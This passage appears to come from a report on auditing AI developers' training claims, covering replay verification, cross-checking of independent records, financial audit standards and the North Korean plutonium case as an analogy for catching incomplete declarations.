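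Training Witnesses moves the replay to the developer's own machines. At every update, the system multiplies the weights by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result. Computing this fingerprint is much faster than saving a copy of the whole model. Changing only a few weights would alter the fingerprint, so anyone trying to keep it the same would have to adjust many weights together. The system also replays about 1% of updates during training, chosen only after it has recorded their results.

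An outside auditor can check the chain of fingerprints without doing any training. The record also contains hashes of short stretches of the training text, so the auditor can search for a particular document. In an open training run, failing to find the document is evidence that the developer did not use it.

All this depends on a program that runs on the developer's computers and signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate it. If that assumption failed, the developer could sign a false record. They also describe a version that replaces the disguised program with a cryptographic proof that the right program ran, but they measured the speed of the disguised version.

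| | OVIG | Training Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who replays | A committee with its own GPUs | A program on the developer's machines |
| When | After training | During training |
| What the auditor must trust | A majority of the committee, and whoever measured the boundary | The signing program |
| Who sees the training data | The committee | Only the developer, unless it chooses to share |
| Added cost | 14.3% more computation, not counting the initial measurements | Up to 19% more time per step at 2 billion parameters |

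Both systems also need protection against repeated attempts. In Training Witnesses, the auditor registers each run in advance and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise, a developer could falsify updates, see whether the program had chosen one for replay, and start again if it had. Even with registration, a single false update has only a 1% chance of being replayed, and the chance of detection reaches 95% only when there are 299 false updates.

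OVIG's requirements are easier to meet if the auditor has enough GPUs to replace the committee and measure the boundary, but the developer would then have to let the auditor see its data and checkpoints. Training Witnesses suits a developer who refuses this access, but the auditor would have to rely on a secret hidden inside a machine that the developer controls, which is a lot to assume in an audit with serious consequences.

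### What a passed replay leaves open

Xia and colleagues state that a successful audit shows the checked segments agree with the sealed records. It does not show that the rest of the run was reported honestly. If one step in a 200-step run is false, a check of ten random steps has a 5% chance of including it. If five steps are false, the chance of including at least one is 23%. An auditor should report this probability with the result, since "passed" could mean that anything from ten steps to the whole run was checked.

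Replay also can't show whether the declared recipe was good. If the developer openly lists harmful training data, a replay on that data will match. Replay can't show how many other recipes the developer tried first, either. SciCheck keeps a permanent list of every recipe submitted for checking, but developers can experiment as much as they like before submitting one.

A larger gap is that a developer could pass a replay of every step of one model's training while training a second model on different machines. Shavit's chip snapshots would help, because the developer would have to explain weights that belonged to no declared run. In his example, each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days. At that rate, a stage like Evon's reinforcement learning, which took 763 GPU-hours, would leave about three snapshots across all the chips, and inspectors would still have to examine a chip that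 held one. Shavit intended the system for much larger runs. It would also need chips with secure logging built in.

Finally, as the Open-1B example showed, replay cannot measure how much computing the developer used. The checkpoints would be the same if the developer had used faster software that gave the same results, or had run other jobs between steps. The auditor therefore has to look for undeclared work in the scheduler record, the power readings and any other records of what the machines were doing.

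## How many records would a forger have to keep consistent?

Scheduler records, power readings and bills can reveal undeclared work only if the developer cannot rewrite them to match its account. A developer may hand over hundreds of consistent files, and the auditor has to judge how hard it would have been to make them agree. The difficulty depends less on the number of files than on how many separate people and organisations control them.

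### Counting sources instead of files

Suppose a developer submits an experiment log, a settings file and the metadata from 100 checkpoints. The auditor should count all of these as one source, because a single training program wrote them. Anyone who can change that program or edit its output can change every file to match.

It helps to sort the records by who can write to them:

| Who can write the record | Examples | What a forger needs |
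|---|---|---|
| Training team | Experiment log, settings, checkpoints and their metadata | Ordinary access to the team's files |
| Cluster administrators | Scheduler record, machine monitoring, storage logs | Administrator rights |
| Outsiders | Cloud provider's usage records, electricity meter, hashes held by someone else | Help from another organisation, or a break-in |

In a small laboratory, the person who trains the model may also administer the machines, in which case the first two rows are a single source. The auditor should therefore ask which accounts can edit or delete each record instead of relying on job titles.

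### What financial auditors require

Financial auditors also have to work with records that the audited company controls, and some companies forge them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that arrives through someone else, and originals are better than copies. If evidence is poor, collecting more of the same type, such as a hundred checkpoint metadata files, does not help.

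The standard also covers electronic documents that a company received from outsiders and gave to the auditor. The auditor must find out how the company received and stored them, and must test either whether the company changed them or the controls that should have prevented changes. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) lets auditors skip the separate test if there is at most a remote possibility that changes made the information unreliable.

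This exception would be hard to justify in a search for undeclared training, because the auditor is checking whether the developer altered its records. It would be safer to get the usage records directly from the cloud provider and compare them with the developer's copy. The developer would then have to explain any differences.

A reliable record may still contain little of what the auditor wants to know. PCAOB's *Evaluating Relevance and Reliability of Audit Evidence Obtained From External Sources* warns that the most relevant information is sometimes not the most reliable. An experiment log describes the training in detail, but the developer writes it. An electricity meter is harder to falsify, but 256 processors each using 600 watts more than when idle would raise the reading by less than 1% in a data centre that draws 20 megawatts.

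The record an auditor starts from also affects what a comparison can detect. The PCAOB distinguishes between checking that recorded transactions took place and checking that the records include every transaction. An auditor who picks lines from the experiment log and looks for the matching jobs is making the first kind of check, which can confirm the declared training but cannot reveal a job that has no log. To find omissions, the auditor should start from the record that the developer controls least, such as the provider's usage data, and check that declared work accounts for every busy hour.

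### Removing three days from the records

An invented case shows how the records depend on one another. A developer rents 256 processors from a cloud provider, which bills for the hours they run. The declared training lasts 26 days. The same job then runs for another 72 hours on undisclosed data, using 256 × 72 = 18,432 processor-hours. The developer releases the resulting model. Each step takes 18 seconds, and the program saves a checkpoint every 1,200 steps, or six hours.

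| | Declared training | Undeclared stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 624 | 72 | 696 |
| Processor-hours | 159,744 | 18,432 | 178,176 |
| Steps | 124,800 | 14,400 | 139,200 |
| Checkpoints | 104 | 12 | 116 |

During the run, the developer also sent the auditor daily hashes of the log, the job list and the latest checkpoint. After the run ended, someone at the company decided to hide its last three days.

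The forger starts by deleting 14,400 steps from the log, then shortens the job in the scheduler record. Finally, the forger deletes the 12 extra checkpoints, puts the released weights in the file for step 124,800, and resets the counters to match. The table shows which tests fail after each change.

| Test | Log changed | Log and scheduler record changed | Log, scheduler record and checkpoints changed |
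|---|---|---|---|
| Last step in the log against the final checkpoint's counter | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Number of checkpoints | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Hours in the log against the scheduler record | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Scheduler record against the provider's usage data | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Scheduler record against power readings | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Files against the daily hashes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
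| Replay of the segment that ends at the released model | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the forger changes the scheduler record, the number of failed tests rises from five to six. The change removes one mismatch but creates two, because the original record agreed with the provider's data and the power readings. Changing the checkpoints as well reduces the number to four, and each of those four tests depends on a measurement or a hash from outside the developer's files.

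The shortened log matches every hash up to day 26, but the hash check still fails. The auditor also holds three hashes from the following days, which match nothing in the edited files.

The forgery could succeed if the outside records were weaker. If the developer had paid a flat monthly fee, the bill would be the same whether the processors were busy or idle, so the forger could claim they had been idle for three days. If the developer also owned the building and its meters, had sent no hashes and refused a replay, the forged records would pass every remaining test.

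### How many people would have to take part?

The next table shows how many sources the forger has to control and the fewest people who could make the changes, assuming that separate companies supply the processors and run the building, and that the auditor holds the hashes.

| Records changed | Sources | Fewest people |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 engineer |
| Log and scheduler record | 2 | 1 engineer and 1 administrator |
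| Log, scheduler record and checkpoints | 2 | The same two |
| All of these, plus usage data and power readings | 4 | 4 people in three organisations |
| All of these, plus the hashes | 5 | 5 people in four organisations |

The training team already controls the checkpoints, so changing them would take more work but no additional accomplices. Even five accomplices could not make the replay succeed, because the auditor computes the result.

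More people may know about the undeclared stage than have to falsify records. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person independently has a 1% chance of revealing a secret, the chance that it stays secret is about 95% with five people and about 6% with 287.

These figures are too favourable to the auditor. Most contributors would never hear about a three-day job on 256 processors, and a company can choose people it trusts. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a violator could rely on a small, carefully vetted and closely watched group. They also expect automating AI development to reduce the number of people who need to know.

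Employees can still help without knowing that anyone has broken a rule. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them confidentially see some of their employer's declarations. An engineer who remembers the cluster being busy on a day when the submitted job list is empty could tell the auditor. The company would regularly send many employees to a building the auditor controls, so that a visit would not single anyone out.

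Rewards might encourage more people to come forward. Baker and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. But interviews cannot replace documents. The PCAOB does not accept interviews with company staff alone as sufficient evidence.

### Five tests or one?

The advantage of independent sources is easy to calculate. Suppose that an auditor has five tests, each of which misses half of all forgeries. If the tests are independent, the chance that a forgery passes all five is:

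0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.1%

If the forger uses one program to generate all the records behind these tests, a program good enough to pass one test may pass them all, and the five tests together may still miss half of the forgeries. In that case, an auditor who multiplied the tests' miss rates would expect them to miss only 1 forgery in 32, which is 16 times too low.

Even a few well-coordinated forgers make a large difference. If one in five uses such a program and the others make independent mistakes, the overall miss rate is:

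0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3.1% = 12.5%

The coordinated forgeries make up only a fifth of the total but four-fifths of those that the auditor misses.

The miss rate of one half is invented, and real tests would have different rates. But all three SciCheck detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried on fabricated runs failed. Because they all examined the same submitted numbers, a fourth detector that did the same would probably have helped little.

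Each extra test also makes an honest run more likely to fail. If each of five independent tests wrongly fails 5% of honest runs, 23% of honest runs will fail at least one. Honest records contain many harmless mismatches, so an auditor who keeps adding tests on the same source gets more false alarms with little improvement in detection. Adding one test that depends on a new source would be better.

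### Editing a real history or inventing a new one

Editing a real history is difficult because each event leaves traces in several places, and the forger may not know about all of them. In the invented case, the undeclared stage came at the end, so the forger didn't have to change any later records. If it had come in the middle, the forger would have had to subtract 14,400 from every later step number and correct the checkpoint names, data positions and learning rates.

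The dates would be harder to keep consistent. The forger could move all the later training three days earlier, but then a machine failure on day 20 would appear in the log on day 17, while the provider's repair record would still show day 20. If the forger left the dates alone, the log would have a three-day gap. The forger could attribute the gap to a repair, but then there should be repair records and low power readings for those days.

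A forger who invents the whole history avoids most of this work, because a script can generate every file from one master timeline of start times, failures, restarts and checkpoint saves. The script can also add the gaps and conflicting totals found in genuine logs, without which the files might look suspiciously tidy.

A long run also produces incident reports, chat messages and notes explaining code changes. A forger writing months of these by hand would work slowly and probably contradict the master timeline somewhere. A language model can write them quickly from that timeline, in the style of each supposed author, which makes the invented history more convincing. An auditor should give such documents little weight unless someone outside the company received them at the time.

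Weights that pass a replay are much harder to invent. For the forged final checkpoint to pass an exact replay, 1,200 steps on the declared data would have to turn the previous checkpoint into the released model. Each step depends on the result of the one before, and there is no known way to get the same billions of numbers without doing the calculation. Forgery is easier if the replay only has to match within a loose tolerance.

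The forger could instead leave the genuine checkpoint from step 124,800 in place. Every segment would then replay correctly, but the chain would not end at the released model. If the declared training had never happened, the forger would have to run it to create a genuine chain. This would take another 159,744 processor-hours, which would appear in the provider's usage data.

### North Korea's declared plutonium

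North Korea controlled nearly all the written records of its nuclear program but could not control what its nuclear materials contained. In May 1992, it gave its first declaration of nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert such material to weapons. North Korea said it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, in a single campaign in 1990.

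*North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) explains how inspectors tested this. They sampled the plutonium and the waste from the separation process. They also took wipe samples from inside the glove boxes, the enclosed cabinets where workers handled the purified plutonium.

The residue contained evidence of its age. Plutonium-241, one form of plutonium, slowly decays into another element, americium. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. About 4.7% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9.2% after two years and 13.5% after three. The glove box samples pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only one.

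The mixture of plutonium types in the waste and the glove boxes also differed from that in the declared product, which suggested that North Korea had processed additional fuel. The fuel seemed to have received more radiation in the reactor than North Korea claimed, so it should have yielded more plutonium.

The IAEA did not treat every discrepancy as a sign of deceit. It noted that reporting errors are common and that closer investigation usually resolves them, as it did for some minor ones here. North Korea argued that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the inspectors had not allowed properly for differences in how the fuel was irradiated. According to Albright, some officials thought this account could explain a few of the inconsistencies, but not the glove box measurements.

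The samples showed that the declaration was incomplete, but not by how much. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) left open whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. If the extra fuel came from a small research reactor, the total was at most a few tens of grams. If it came from the larger reactor at the same site, the total could have been several kilograms, which is the scale needed for a bomb.

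To find out, the IAEA asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused, saying both were military sites. Satellite photographs showed that someone had covered one with earth and landscaped it, and had piled earth around the lower floor of a building at the other. In 1994, North Korea emptied the larger reactor without letting inspectors select fuel rods from known positions. Those rods could have shown how long the fuel had been there. About ten years after the first inspections, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

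An explanation for one mismatch in training records has to fit the other evidence too. North Korea's account of the old waste did not. An auditor can also prove that a declaration is incomplete without learning what is missing. For example, finding 18,432 unexplained processor-hours would not show what the developer had trained. Evidence can disappear during a dispute, so the auditor and developer should agree in advance on which checkpoints and meter readings to keep, and on what further access a serious mismatch would trigger.

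The main difference is that model weights have no equivalent of americium. North Korea could not stop plutonium from decaying, and it failed to remove every trace from the glove boxes. A developer can delete a checkpoint completely, and anyone who edits a file can set its dates. Training records therefore need an outside witness while the run is in progress, such as a meter or someone who receives hashes. Auditors of training do have one advantage, since they can repeat part of a run if they have the right checkpoints and data, while nobody could run North Korea's reactor again to check its history.

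The comparison with financial audits is also limited because banks, customers and suppliers keep their own records of a company's transactions and can lose money if those records are wrong. A developer that trains on its own machines in its own building may deal with almost no one who has an independent record of the run.

### Are many records enough if one company owns them?

There seems to be no public case of an auditor catching an AI developer forging training records by comparing them in this way. This is only weak evidence that developers are honest, because outsiders have rarely had the access they would need. The lack of cases also means we can't yet tell from experience how much protection a large number of records provides.

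The optimistic argument is that a forger has to get every record right, because an auditor needs to find only one contradiction. A large run involves many systems and people, and each additional change creates another chance of a mistake or a leak. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that combined verification methods strengthen one another, because anyone trying to defeat a technical check may need help from people who could report it. They also expect forged financial documents to be harder to maintain when employees can speak to inspectors.

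A sceptic would argue that records under one owner amount to one source, however many there are. Even the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart propose relies on outsiders to check the data centre's own register. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, go further and explore how the chips themselves could produce trustworthy reports of how much computing they did. They consider components such as secure meters, clocks and counters that can only increase. If every chip produced a signed operation count, a forger would have to do more than change the scheduler record.

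Such chips would sit in the developer's building and have to resist tampering by their owner, which O'Gara and colleagues list among the unsolved challenges. Baker and colleagues describe the track record of hardware security as mixed at best. They cite a report by Intel that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in this kind of security technology from Intel and AMD.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different forgers. The number of independent sources depends on whom the auditor suspects:

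| Suspected forger | Sources that remain independent in the invented case |
|---|---|
| One engineer acting alone | Scheduler record, provider's usage data, power readings, auditor's hashes |
| The whole company | Provider's usage data, power readings, auditor's hashes |
| A state that can give orders to local companies | Hashes held abroad, measurements by foreign inspectors |

The optimists are probably right about a single engineer, who would have to deceive or recruit colleagues who run other systems. Ordinary company records could also expose the attempt. The sceptics have the stronger case if the company's leaders have decided to hide the training, because they can order changes to every internal record.

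Sending regular hashes takes little effort and makes a company-wide forgery harder. If the developer has to send hashes of its log and job list every evening, it needs a false log and a false job list by the evening of the first day of undeclared work, and it has to stick to them for the rest of the run. A hash cannot show that an entry was true to begin with, so the auditor still needs at least one outside measurement for the same hours, such as the provider's usage data.
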